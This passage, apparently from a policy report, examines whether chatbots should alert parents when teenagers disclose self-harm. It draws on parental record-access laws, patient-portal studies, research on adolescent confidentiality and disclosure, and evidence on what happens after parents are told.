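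A mother could thus learn that her son has depression without reading what he told his therapist. A parent who gets an AI-generated profile is in a somewhat similar position, with a conclusion but not the words behind it. But the son's diagnosis came from a clinician who met him, and his mother can ask that clinician to explain it.

The law took effect on May 5, 2026, according to the Tennessee Medical Association's *Final PC 883 (SB 259) Parent Access to Minor Children Records Summary*. Clinicians can withhold these records only if they must report abuse and believe that access is reasonably likely to endanger the child's life or physical safety. Reneau opposed a further exception for "psychological harm", which she thought would let clinicians shut parents out for ideological reasons. Without that exception, a gay teenager whose parents would be cruel but not violent has little protection.

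The bill also requires clinicians to tell a parent when a minor has suicidal thoughts, seems able to attempt suicide and is likely to do so unless someone prevents it. Although the state strongly favours parents' rights, it doesn't make clinicians report every ambiguous remark. Meta has a lower threshold and alerts a parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

Louisiana has gone further in one respect. State law used to let doctors decide whether to tell parents about a minor's treatment, whatever the minor wanted. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), a law in force since August 1, 2026 removes that provision and lets parents obtain a minor's medical records. Minors can still consent on their own to contraception and to treatment for substance misuse or sexually transmitted infections. The digest mentions no exception for records of that care, so parents might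 be able to read about treatment their child got without their permission. JD Supra's *Minor Records, Major Problems* describes the risk for clinics, which may break a state access law if they withhold too much and a privacy law if they release too much.

In Texas, medical record systems must give parents complete and immediate access to their child's records unless a law or court order restricts it. The bill's sponsor complained that some systems let parents in only if the child agreed, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Alabama raised the age at which minors can generally consent to care from 14 to 16, according to Mondaq's *Alabama Legislature Raises Age of Consent for Medical Treatment of a Minor*. It also gave parents access to records unless a court restricts it or the parent is under investigation for a crime against the child, an exception that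 doesn't protect a child who has told only her doctor about the crime.

Idaho's 2024 law giving parents access to therapy notes raised the same problem. East Idaho News' *New ‘wide-sweeping’ Idaho law gives parents rights to access therapy notes* reports that state police feared the law could hinder investigations of parents who sexually abuse their children. Senator Kelly Anthon, who sponsored the law, said parents have a "natural right" to raise their children and that it doesn't stop a child from getting help.

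Some of these bills have not become law. Michigan's House passed one by 61 votes to 46 in June 2026 (Hope, 2026, *House votes for parental access to medical records of minor children*). Wisconsin's governor vetoed another, which the ACLU of Wisconsin had opposed (*AB-806/SB-799*, 2025).

### When the notes went online

Online patient records are the closest medical precedent for an automatic report. Parents who wanted a paper record usually had to ask for it, which gave staff time to check it for confidential information. With an online patient portal, a parent may be able to read a doctor's note the same evening.

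Federal rules have made it more common for parents to see what an adolescent tells a doctor. A 2020 rule issued under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires health systems to give patients and their legal representatives electronic access to records, and bans "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with that access. The rule helps patients get their test results sooner. But if a doctor writes down what a 15-year-old said about drinking, her parents may read it.

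The rule has an exception for preventing harm, but a doctor can't use it merely to protect a teenager's trust. According to *FAQ Topics*, the federal guidance on the rule, the doctor must reasonably believe that withholding the information will substantially reduce a risk of substantial harm. A separate privacy exception can cover information that a patient asks to keep private. Teenagers may not know they can ask, and a cautious doctor might not tell them because the rule forbids clinicians to "improperly encourage or induce" such a request.

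Hospitals try to protect a teenager's confidentiality by giving her and her parent separate accounts. The teenager can read her record, including the confidential parts, and write to her doctor. The parent's "proxy" account shows only selected parts of the record. This works only if clinicians file confidential notes where the proxy account can't show them, and if the parent doesn't use the teenager's login.

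Many parents use their adolescent's patient portal account. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 25,642 messages from 3,429 accounts belonging to patients aged 13 to 18 at three American children's hospitals. The researchers' software looked for signs that a parent had written a message, such as the phrase "my daughter", references to the patient in the third person or a parent's name at the end. It flagged between 52% and 57% of the accounts. Doctors then read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital and found that the software had missed between 19% and 28% of the accounts that parents had used. The researchers therefore raised their estimates to between 64% and 76%.

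Those percentages cover only accounts that had sent a message. At two of the hospitals, about two thirds of teenagers' accounts had never sent one. If parents had used none of the accounts that never sent a message, they would have used about 21% of all teenagers' accounts at those two hospitals and 55% at the third. The true figures are probably higher, since a parent can read a record without writing to the doctor.

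Ip and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these parents were snooping. Hospital staff may have given some of them the wrong login, and some teenagers may have shared theirs willingly. Fewer than one in ten of the accounts had a registered proxy account, so many parents may not have known they were supposed to have their own. The flagged share fell with age, from around 60% at 13 to between 40% and 50% at 17.

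At two hospitals, accounts that parents had used were much less likely to contain a teenager's message about a sensitive subject such as birth control, drugs or mental health. Teenagers may have held back because their parents could read the messages, but those with something sensitive to discuss may also have guarded their passwords more carefully. The sample was also small.

Ip and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,000 parents in which most favoured access to adolescents' records, although they also believed that it would lead adolescents to withhold information from doctors. Researchers at Stanford have since tested a language model that detects parents writing from teenagers' accounts (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024, *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*). A hospital using it to protect teenagers' privacy would have to scan the messages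 sent from their accounts.

Hospitals haven't solved the problem of protecting adolescents' data. In February, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) was still asking health-record companies, clinicians, insurers and policymakers to work together on it.

Linked chatbot accounts have a similar weakness. OpenAI can keep its alerts brief, but Dana's mother can read every chat if she knows the password. She is perhaps less likely to know it than the password to Dana's hospital account, because parents often set up a child's medical account, while teenagers usually open their own chatbot accounts.

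### A 15-year-old who mentions self-harm

Suppose that after her bad week Dana sees her doctor, who sends her mother to the waiting room and explains the limits of confidentiality. Dana says, "Sometimes I hurt myself." She doesn't mention a plan to kill herself.

The doctor can look at her arms and ask what she does, how often, and whether she ever wants to die. The doctor would also want to know whether she has attempted suicide before, what she could use at home, and whether she feels safe there. The table compares what might happen in different circumstances if she instead types the same sentence to a chatbot at one in the morning.

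| What else is true | What the doctor would probably do | What a chatbot alert might do |
|---|---|---|
| She scratched her arm twice, doesn't want to die and feels safe at home | Keep it private for now, encourage her to tell her mother and see her again soon | Meta would probably alert her mother; OpenAI might not, because its reviewers look for acute distress |
| She cuts herself most nights, sometimes wants to die and knows where the tablets are | Tell Dana that her mother has to know, bring her mother in and arrange urgent help | Either company should alert her mother if Dana has typed enough of this |
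| Her mother's boyfriend hits her | Report the suspected abuse and consider whether telling her mother would put her in danger | Alert her mother, who may tell the boyfriend |

In the first case, some doctors would tell Dana's mother anyway, and they could defend that under the American guidance. A doctor who kept quiet would still have arranged to see Dana again and could tell her mother later if Dana got worse. That doctor would also have to be careful with the note, because Dana's mother might read it that evening if she uses Dana's portal login.

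The chatbot could ask Dana the same questions, and she might answer more freely than she would in a clinic. But the people who review OpenAI's and Meta's alerts see only what she has already written, and neither company describes them asking her anything. If she closes the laptop after one sentence, they have to decide whether to send an alert based on that sentence. If they alert her mother, she gets the news without the preparation a doctor would provide, and may wake Dana to ask what it means.

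### Is a chatbot enough like a doctor?

A doctor who keeps Dana's secret is responsible for that choice. The doctor owes her a duty of care, could lose their licence, and can examine her again next week. If a chatbot keeps the secret, perhaps no adult knows about it. The company that runs the chatbot therefore has a weaker case than the doctor for keeping quiet about a grave danger.

That doesn't entitle parents to everything else. Confidentiality protects the patient, and Dana still has an interest in privacy when she confides in an unlicensed AI. Most people would think it wrong for her mother to read her diary every evening, even though no professional duty of confidentiality covers it.

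Without that training, a chatbot is also worse at deciding when to break a confidence. In June 2026 guidance on chatbots, the American Academy of Pediatrics noted that expert reviewers had rated psychotherapy chatbots used by young people poor at assessing safety risks. It also cited a warning that general-purpose chatbots often lack expert oversight and haven't been tested as medical tools are. A company can hire clinicians to review alerts, but those clinicians can't examine Dana's arms. A running profile would require many more such judgements than an alert about immediate danger.

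A chatbot's one advantage is that it may hear from Dana every night, while her doctor might see her once a year. It could notice long before her next appointment that she has stopped sleeping. But her mother probably drove her to the clinic and knows that an adult has spoken to her, while she may not know that Dana confides in a chatbot.

Some of what doctors do needs no medical training. A chatbot could explain the limits of privacy before a teenager confides in it, and warn her before telling her mother anything. But the company would then have to keep to those limits. If Dana had told ChatGPT about her eating in June 2026 because she knew that only self-harm led to an alert, she would have been relying on a rule that OpenAI changed two months later.

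## Do people confide less when they may be reported?

Teenagers seem to tell adults less when they expect a parent to hear about it, and the drop may be largest for suicidal thoughts. But nobody has measured how much less people tell a chatbot that might report them. Many more parents will learn of a danger through alerts if the drop is small, but if it is very large, fewer adults may find out than if there were no alerts.

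### Promises of confidentiality

The best experiment on this question was published in 1997, 25 years before ChatGPT was released. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues played a tape of a visit to the doctor to 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random. The doctor promised to keep everything private in the first, promised conditional confidentiality in the second, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. The students then answered anonymous questions about how they would behave with that doctor.

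Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to see the doctor again, which was 67% with a promise and 53% without one.

Because the students were randomly assigned, the promises probably caused these differences. But more than half of the students wouldn't have raised a sensitive subject even with a promise, so concern about confidentiality is only part of why teenagers keep quiet. The students were also imagining a visit to a stranger they heard on tape, and they might decide differently in a real clinic. None of them heard a doctor say, "I will tell your parents," so the experiment measured only the effect of reassurance, and a warning may have a quite different effect.

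### What girls said they would do, and what teenagers did

In the spring of 1999, Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin (*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, 2002). Of these girls, 59% said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they wanted prescription contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections.

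The questionnaire made it clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. Even so, 11% of the girls said they would delay or give up tests or treatment for infections. Some teenagers might similarly stop writing to a chatbot about sex or drugs because they know it reports self-harm.

These stated intentions may overstate what girls would actually do. A girl who dislikes a proposed rule can threaten to leave the clinic without losing anything, then come back because she needs the pill. The 59% also includes girls who would give up only one service. *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors* (Jones and Boonstra, 2004) reviewed three surveys from 1978 to 2001 in which between 52% and 77% of girls said they would keep going to the clinic.

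Jones, Purcell and colleagues (2005), in *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services*, surveyed 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, and about 60% said their parents knew they went there, according to MDedge. A notice to parents is unlikely to deter a girl whose parents already know. But all these surveys questioned girls who had come to a clinic, so they missed any who stayed away for fear that their parents would find out.

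Until October 1992, Connecticut required a parent's consent before a minor could have an HIV test. Jones and Boonstra report that in the year after the state let minors consent for themselves, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and the number of tests they had rose by 104%. Testing among people aged 18 to 22 fell over the same period, so a general rise in testing can't explain the increase.

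In April 1998, the only public health clinic in McHenry County, Illinois, began requiring parental consent for prescription contraceptives. Over the next two years, the share of births to women under 19 rose in the county while it fell in similar counties nearby. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one county and many things affect births.

Both rules concerned consent, which a parent can refuse. An alert can't stop anyone from typing, so it may deter fewer people than the rules did.

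The closest evidence on self-harm alerts comes from research interviews and questionnaires that ask teenagers about suicidal thoughts. *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) compared what adolescents aged 12 to 17 reported under different promises about confidentiality. Of those who learned that the researchers would share information with parents, 1% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 8% of those promised confidentiality, according to *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013).

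If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in eight of the teenagers who would have reported suicidal thoughts kept quiet. That is a far bigger effect than Ford and colleagues found. But the groups may have differed, and when only 1% of a group says yes, a few more honest answers would change the result a lot. Teenagers also get little relief from telling a researcher about suicidal thoughts, while someone who writes to a chatbot late at night wants an answer and might risk being reported to get one.

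### Who holds back?

Asked what had stopped them from being honest with professionals about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, American teenagers most often chose the worry that a therapist or paediatrician would tell their parents. This finding comes from *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021), which used Instagram advertisements to recruit more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had hurt themselves or thought about suicide. They had confided most often in friends.

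Some young people kept quiet because they feared punishment, but fear of worrying their parents was also among the most common reasons. In *Seen but not heard*, an interview study of young people referred to mental health services because they were suicidal, one said they hadn't wanted their mother to know because "she's going through a lot with her husband". A more gently worded alert wouldn't solve that problem, since the teenager wanted to keep any bad news from her.

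Teenagers' past experiences of disclosure matter too. Nearly half of the participants in the study by Fox and colleagues said a therapist had told a parent about their self-harm or suicidal thoughts without permission, or had forced them to tell a parent themselves. Those who had experienced only this kind of disclosure were the most likely to say they later hid things from therapists or lied to them. Teenagers whose therapists had only ever told a parent with their permission, or helped them tell a parent, often said the experience had made them more open in therapy. The method of telling may not explain the whole difference, because participants were relying on memory and therapists may be more likely to override a teenager who already distrusts them.

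Young adults also hold back. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, most often because they doubted that what they shared would stay confidential. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) reports on 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts. When asked why, 70% described a fear of practical consequences, mainly being held in a hospital against their will. Some expected this even if they admitted only to mild thoughts.

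The people who stay silent may be those a reporting system is most meant to find. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of a national American study in which boys who had avoided health care over confidentiality concerns were more likely to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts than boys without such concerns. If the same is true of chatbot users, a company that received a tenth fewer disclosures could miss well over a tenth of the serious ones.

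A school may be an even less welcome recipient than a parent. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed high school students and found that 68% had concerns about privacy at a school health centre.

### How parents find out about their children's lives

Most of what parents know about a teenager's life is what the teenager chooses to tell them. For years, researchers measured parental supervision by asking parents how much they knew about where their children went and with whom. Children of well-informed parents got into less trouble, so it seemed right to advise parents to watch their children closely.

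Stattin and Kerr (2000) questioned this reading in *Parental Monitoring*. A mother may know about a party because she asked, because she has a rule that her son must tell her where he is going, or because he told her without being asked. When Stattin and Kerr measured these separately among Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, what the children volunteered explained the parents' knowledge better than questions or rules did.

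Other researchers thought it was too early to conclude that parents' efforts matter little. A boy who has done nothing wrong has less to hide, so openness may partly be a result of good behaviour. Parents also influence how much their children tell them, for example by not shouting when they hear something bad. Some studies that followed families over time found that parental control reduced bad behaviour directly, even where it added little to what parents knew. A curfew, for example, can keep a boy out of trouble even if his mother learns nothing about his friends from it.

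The dispute is mostly about whether parents can prevent misbehaviour, and much less about where their knowledge comes from. The source of that knowledge matters more for a mother who wants to know how her daughter feels, because she can't learn that by setting a curfew.

Parents who secretly check on their children may end up knowing less about them. Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed Dutch teenagers and their parents over several years. Teenagers who felt their parents had invaded their privacy tended to become more secretive, and their parents then knew less about them. A parent may also snoop because a child has started to withdraw, though following families over time makes it easier to tell which came first.

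An alert could therefore lead Dana to tell her mother less. Suppose Dana would have told her about the group chat at dinner on Friday. If an alert arrives on Wednesday and leads to an argument, Dana may say nothing about her friends for months. A safety alert that Dana agreed to in advance might do less damage than a parent secretly reading her phone. But Dana might resent the alert more, because it came from the AI she had confided in.

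### Why people confide in machines

People seem to confide more in a machine when they think no human is involved. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published an experiment with a virtual human, an animated on-screen character that interviewed people. Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that 239 adults came to a laboratory for something like a first clinic appointment. About half believed they were talking only to a computer, and the rest believed a person was involved.

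According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants who believed they were alone with a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and answered more honestly, than those who thought a hidden observer was present. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging". The observer was a stranger whom the participants would probably never meet again. A parent could have a much larger effect on a teenager, who has to live with that parent afterward.

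For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for several months. Participants often told a chatbot things they wouldn't tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgment. One said that anyone who wanted to know "all of my deepest fears and insecurities" would only have to log in to the chatbots. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) also told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

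Some people confide in a chatbot specifically to avoid what they fear would happen if they told a person. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, who had turned to AI mostly for this reason and less often because they couldn't get care. They feared burdening people they loved, being judged, and consequences they couldn't control. An alert from ChatGPT to a relative would expose them to all three.

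Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, however, worried about privacy but confided anyway because they had nowhere better to go. Those who knew most about how companies use data weren't reliably more careful. One expected companies to use the data anyway and wanted to get some benefit from it too. Still, people see no harm when a company trains a model on their secrets, whereas a mother who hears that her daughter is cutting herself will act immediately. Teenagers who confide despite the risk of companies using their data might hold back if their parents could be told.

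Some users may also confide because they misunderstand the privacy rules. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes that many people believe health privacy laws such as HIPAA protect their chats, though these laws don't cover most chatbots. An honest notice about reporting could lead these people to write less. A company shouldn't keep the notice vague to avoid this, because users would then confide under a false impression.

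No published experiment seems to have tested whether people confide less in a chatbot that may report them. Researchers have come close by studying privacy controls, and *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) examined the effect of presenting a chatbot as one that forgets what people tell it. In a direct test, researchers would tell some users that nobody else will hear anything, others that a named person will hear about serious danger, and others that this person will get a weekly profile. They would then compare what people wrote. They couldn't ethically promise confidentiality to a teenager who might be suicidal, but they could start with adults and less dangerous secrets, such as debts or failed exams.

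### What Dana might do instead

Dana could keep Wednesday night to herself. Her mother would then get no alert, but Dana wouldn't get an answer either, not even a hotline number. About half of students at monitored schools already say they aren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts online. A therapist who works with suicidal people predicts in Speaking of Suicide (2025) that "far fewer suicidal people will confide" in ChatGPT if it notifies others. The therapist also thinks many would be worse off alone with their thoughts than with a well-designed chatbot.

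She could also write in a way that the software misses. She might say "my friend" when she means herself, present what she says as fiction, or use a private code, as the Ash user did with colours. That user explained the code to the chatbot, but Dana would have no reason to explain a code she was using to avoid an alert. The chatbot would then misunderstand her too, and might offer writing tips when she needs someone to ask whether she is safe.

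Dana could keep the chatbot's help by opening a second account. She could do her chemistry on the linked account and use the second one at night. Her mother would be falsely reassured, because the linked account would look like that of a cheerful girl who likes banana bread.

Dana could also move to another company's chatbot. Some of the adults in Vecchione and colleagues' study did this for milder reasons, choosing Claude over ChatGPT because of its reputation on privacy, or using a service that didn't require an account. A teenager who moves to escape alerts might end up with a less safe chatbot, since companies that don't send alerts may lack other protections too. OpenAI would also see fewer dangerous conversations, so its figures would improve even though no teenager was safer.

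Some teenagers will keep confiding because they want somebody to find out, like the student near Seattle who wrote messages for a Gaggle reader to see. For them, a chatbot that can alert an adult may be more useful than one that can't.

### When silence cancels detection

If all 500 at-risk teenagers in the earlier calculation confided in a chatbot that never reported anyone, and the chatbot persuaded a fifth of them to tell an adult themselves, 100 would reach an adult without any alerts.

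Now the company starts alerting parents, and its system catches 80% of those who confide. The chatbot still persuades a fifth of the ones it misses. The number who reach an adult is then:

number who still confide × [0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)] = number who still confide × 0.84

| What happens | Still confide | Parents alerted | Persuaded to tell an adult | Total who reach an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
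| No alerts | 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts, and nobody stops confiding | 500 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Alerts, and a quarter stop | 375 | 300 | 15 | 315 |
| Alerts, and half stop | 250 | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Alerts, and 88% stop | 60 | 48 | about 2 | about 50 |

Alerts do better than no alerts unless about 76% of these teenagers stop confiding. If half stopped, a company would, on these numbers, still reach twice as many adults with alerts as without them. But the study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues, taken at face value, would suggest a fall of 88%, and then the company would reach half as many adults with alerts as without them.

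A weaker system loses its advantage sooner. If it detected only 30% of those who confide, alerts would stop being worthwhile once about 55% of the teenagers had stopped confiding. A company that announces alerts but seldom sends them, as Common Sense Media's tests suggest OpenAI did, may cause most of the loss of trust that alerts bring, with little of the benefit.

Reporting more to parents can also mean that adults learn about fewer teenagers in danger. Suppose 500 such teenagers would confide in a chatbot if nothing were reported. If parents get only safety alerts, suppose a tenth of the teenagers stop confiding and the alerts catch 84% of the rest. Then 450 still confide, and an adult learns about 378 of them. Now suppose parents get a running psychological profile instead. It catches 96% of those who confide, but 40% of the teenagers stop because they don't want their mothers to read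 about every bad mood. Then 300 still confide, and an adult learns about 288 of them, 90 fewer than with safety alerts.

Silence also makes the remaining alerts less reliable. If half of the teenagers at risk stop writing about it, the system with 99% specificity described earlier sends 200 correct alerts instead of 400. People writing horror stories and jokes have nothing to hide and keep writing them, so false alarms stay at about 995. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 29% to 17%.

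Nobody has measured the most important number in this calculation, the share of at-risk users who stop confiding once they know that a chatbot may report them. The share whom a chatbot persuades to tell someone is also made up, and if it were higher, alerts would add less. The calculation also assumes that all teenagers are equally likely to stop confiding. If those with violent parents stop first, they may be spared a dangerous alert, but they are left without help from anyone.

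A fall in confiding would be hard to measure. OpenAI could compare what teenagers write before and after they link their account to a parent's, but it couldn't see what they write on a second account or to another company's chatbot. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) also points out that teenagers who tend to hide suicidal thoughts may not volunteer for studies of such thoughts.

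### Would clear, narrow limits cost much?

People who favour alerts can reply that most of this silence comes from uncertainty. If Dana knows that her mother will hear only about a serious danger, she can keep complaining about her friends. *A Matter of Trust* reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with mental health professionals. It also reports that young patients are often unsure which topics a doctor may pass on, and that most in one study had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

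Ford and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. Of the students whose doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, 62% were willing to see the doctor again, compared with 53% of those whose doctor didn't mention confidentiality and 72% of those who heard an unlimited promise. The exceptions lowered willingness by about 10 percentage points, but a limited promise still seemed better than none. The gain over no promise is uncertain, because with groups of this size it could be anywhere from about −1 to 19 points.

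These figures measure students' willingness to return. The figure of 46.5% who would discuss sensitive subjects combines the groups given each promise, so it doesn't show whether the exceptions made students hold anything back. Ford and colleagues called for research to find wording that explains the limits of confidentiality without putting teenagers off care.

It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to a chatbot, because people start from different expectations. A teenager in a clinic may already suspect that the doctor will talk to her mother. If the doctor says, "This stays between us unless you're in serious danger," she learns that she has more privacy than she feared, which could make her more open. A teenager alone with ChatGPT may assume that nobody else will ever know. If it gives her the same assurance, she learns that she has less privacy than she thought and could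 become less open.

A teenager also has to believe the promise of confidentiality. Jones and Boonstra describe a small study in which high school students heard a statement of conditional confidentiality, and 62% still thought that a doctor would tell parents if their child had a sexually transmitted infection. Companies may find it even harder to convince teenagers that they will report only serious danger, especially if they keep adding to the list of things they report.

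## Does telling a parent or school help the young person?

Telling a parent can help a young person in danger, because many parents don't know about the danger and can lock up medication or arrange care once they do. There is less evidence that the young person then gets better, and some parents respond in ways that make things worse.

### Many parents don't know

When adolescents reported thoughts of killing themselves, 50% of their parents were unaware of those thoughts, according to Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019) in *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*. When adolescents reported recurrent thoughts of death, 76% of parents were unaware. The sample included 5,137 people aged 11 to 17 from a large network of children's health services in Philadelphia. Each was paired with an adult, nearly always a parent, and both answered questions about the young person's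 suicidal thoughts.

The interviews covered thoughts at any time in the adolescent's life, so some may have passed years before, and a parent who missed them then couldn't do much about them now. But *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* had similar findings. In that study, 13.3% of the young people said they had thought of killing themselves, and about six in ten of those young people's caregivers said their child hadn't.

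Friends are more likely than adults to know about a young person's self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but they seldom suggest telling an adult. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) reviews studies in which 69% to 80% of the adolescents who had told anyone about self-harm or suicidal thoughts had told someone their own age. In another study it cites, only 12% of the friends who were told suggested telling an adult. A chatbot that alerts a parent could therefore pass on something that would otherwise stay among teenagers.

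### Locking up the tablets

A parent who is told can make the home safer the same evening. In the United States, this often means locking up guns as well as medicines. *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement* (Ketabchi, Gittelman and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 82% of the guns used in young people's suicides belonged to a relative. It also cites a study in which the odds of a firearm suicide were almost 80% lower where families locked up their guns and ammunition.

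Parents seem to act on advice about storing medicines safely. *Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths* (Miller, Salhi and colleagues, 2020) studied 575 caregivers whose children, aged 10 to 17, had gone to an emergency department over a behavioural health concern. Four hospitals introduced counselling on safe storage at different times, so the researchers could compare families seen before and after it began. Two weeks after the visit, the odds that a caregiver had improved how they stored medicines were about twice as high with counselling, even after the researchers adjusted for changes over time. The apparent effect on gun storage disappeared with that adjustment, but only 208 of the caregivers owned a gun.

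Ketabchi and colleagues gave the same kind of counselling to 200 caregivers with guns at home, and also gave half of them cable locks. A month later, the share who said they kept all medicines locked up had risen from around 43% to 87% in both groups. No group went without counselling, so the fright of the hospital visit may explain some of the change. About a third of the caregivers didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may have wanted to sound responsible.

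Both studies tested advice that hospital staff gave in person to parents who already knew something was wrong. A parent who gets a text alert at one in the morning may get no advice. If Dana's mother reads only that her daughter may be thinking of self-harm, she might sit up with her all night but not think about the medicine in the bathroom cabinet.

### Getting from a flag to treatment

The best trial of whether finding more young people in trouble leads to more treatment took place in 14 Pennsylvania high schools. *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents* (Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned some grades in each school to fill in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, while in the other grades staff referred students whose behaviour worried them, as usual. A school team then decided who needed follow-up.

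| Stage | Grades with the questionnaire (6,473 students) | Other grades (6,436 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for possible depression | 1,026 | 200 |
| Team confirmed a need for follow-up | 233 | 64 |
| Started treatment or another service | 80 | 35 |

The questionnaire led to five times as many flags and a little over twice as many students starting treatment, a gain of 45 students. More than nine in ten of the flagged students did not count as starting treatment. Some of them may have got help that nobody recorded, because the schools' notes often included a meeting or a referral but not what happened afterward.

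An alert to a parent may not lead to an appointment. Of the 297 students whose need the teams confirmed, 180 didn't start treatment. In 81 of those cases, the school couldn't get a parent's permission. The parents may have refused, or the school may never have reached them. Another 61 students were already in treatment, and 20 refused it.

*The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents* reports on a European trial that invited students to an interview with a professional if their questionnaires suggested a problem. The trial found no effect on how many students used professional services. Only 41% of the eligible students completed both stages.

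### Does treatment through the family work?

Some treatments that involve parents help young people who self-harm, though results for family therapy are mixed. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (Johansson, Wilbe Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 randomised trials. The most convincing results were for dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches young people to manage intense emotions and usually included family sessions in these trials. Across three trials with 283 participants, it reduced the share who harmed themselves by about 12 percentage points compared with other care.

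In the largest trial, of 832 adolescents, family therapy did not reduce self-harm but lowered the odds of suicidal thoughts by about a third. *Effectiveness of Attachment-Based Family Therapy for Suicidal Adolescents and Young Adults* (Schulte-Frankenfeld, Breedvelt and colleagues, 2024) pooled four small trials of a therapy that tries to repair trust between parent and child. It found no significant advantage over the alternatives, but the trials were too small to rule one out.

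It is also unclear whether treatment prevents deaths. In *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, Mughal, Young and colleagues combined trials with 3,470 adolescents and found less repeat self-harm and fewer suicide attempts among those treated, but no fewer deaths. Deaths were probably too rare, even among this many participants, to show whether treatment prevents them.

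One trial did find a large difference in deaths among 448 adolescents hospitalized because of suicide risk. Half of them, with their parents' approval, chose several adults from their family, school or community to support them, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Over the next 11 to 14 years, two people in that group died, compared with 13 in the group that got the usual treatment. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (2019) calls for replication because the trial wasn't originally designed to compare deaths.

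The trial didn't compare adults the adolescents chose with adults someone else chose, so the choice may not be what helped. But the trial is still a reason to take the choice of recipient seriously. ChatGPT gives that choice to adult users but not to teenagers.

### When a parent makes things worse

An alert is most dangerous when the parent is causing the distress. A girl whose father abuses her may write about wanting to die without explaining why. If the alert goes to him, he learns that she has started talking, and he has a strong motive to stop her.

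Parents who aren't the abuser can also respond badly. *How many times did I not want to live a life*, a paper on abuse and self-injury, cites figures on 487 men who had told someone in childhood about sexual abuse. About 57% said their mothers had believed them, but only 29% had felt supported by their mothers. Of those who told somebody else, 79% were believed and 34% felt supported. In *Unveiling Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in China*, 38 children in 353 cases had told family or friends of their own accord, and 26 of them met with scolding, disbelief, mockery or silence. One survivor told her father at once, and he said she must have misunderstood. People who were believed and helped may be less likely to write about it later, so these figures may overstate how badly adults respond.

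An alert could also lead to a gay or transgender teenager being outed. ChatGPT's alert wouldn't reveal that Dana is gay, but her mother would probably ask what was wrong and might search her phone for the answer. *Stress of being outed to parents, LGBTQ family support, and depressive symptoms* (McCauley et al., 2024) used a 2017 survey of 9,272 LGBTQ Americans aged 13 to 17, about 30% of whom said someone had outed them to their parents. Those teenagers had more symptoms of depression and less family support than the rest. The survey can't show that outing caused this, since hostile parents may also be more likely to pry.

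The parents' reaction seems to matter a lot. In *Family rejection as a predictor of negative health outcomes* (2009), Ryan and colleagues asked lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults how their families had treated them as teenagers. Those who remembered a lot of rejection were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who remembered little or none, and 5.9 times as likely to report high levels of depression, according to Snapp and Watson (2021). However, unhappy adults may remember their parents as harsher than they actually were.

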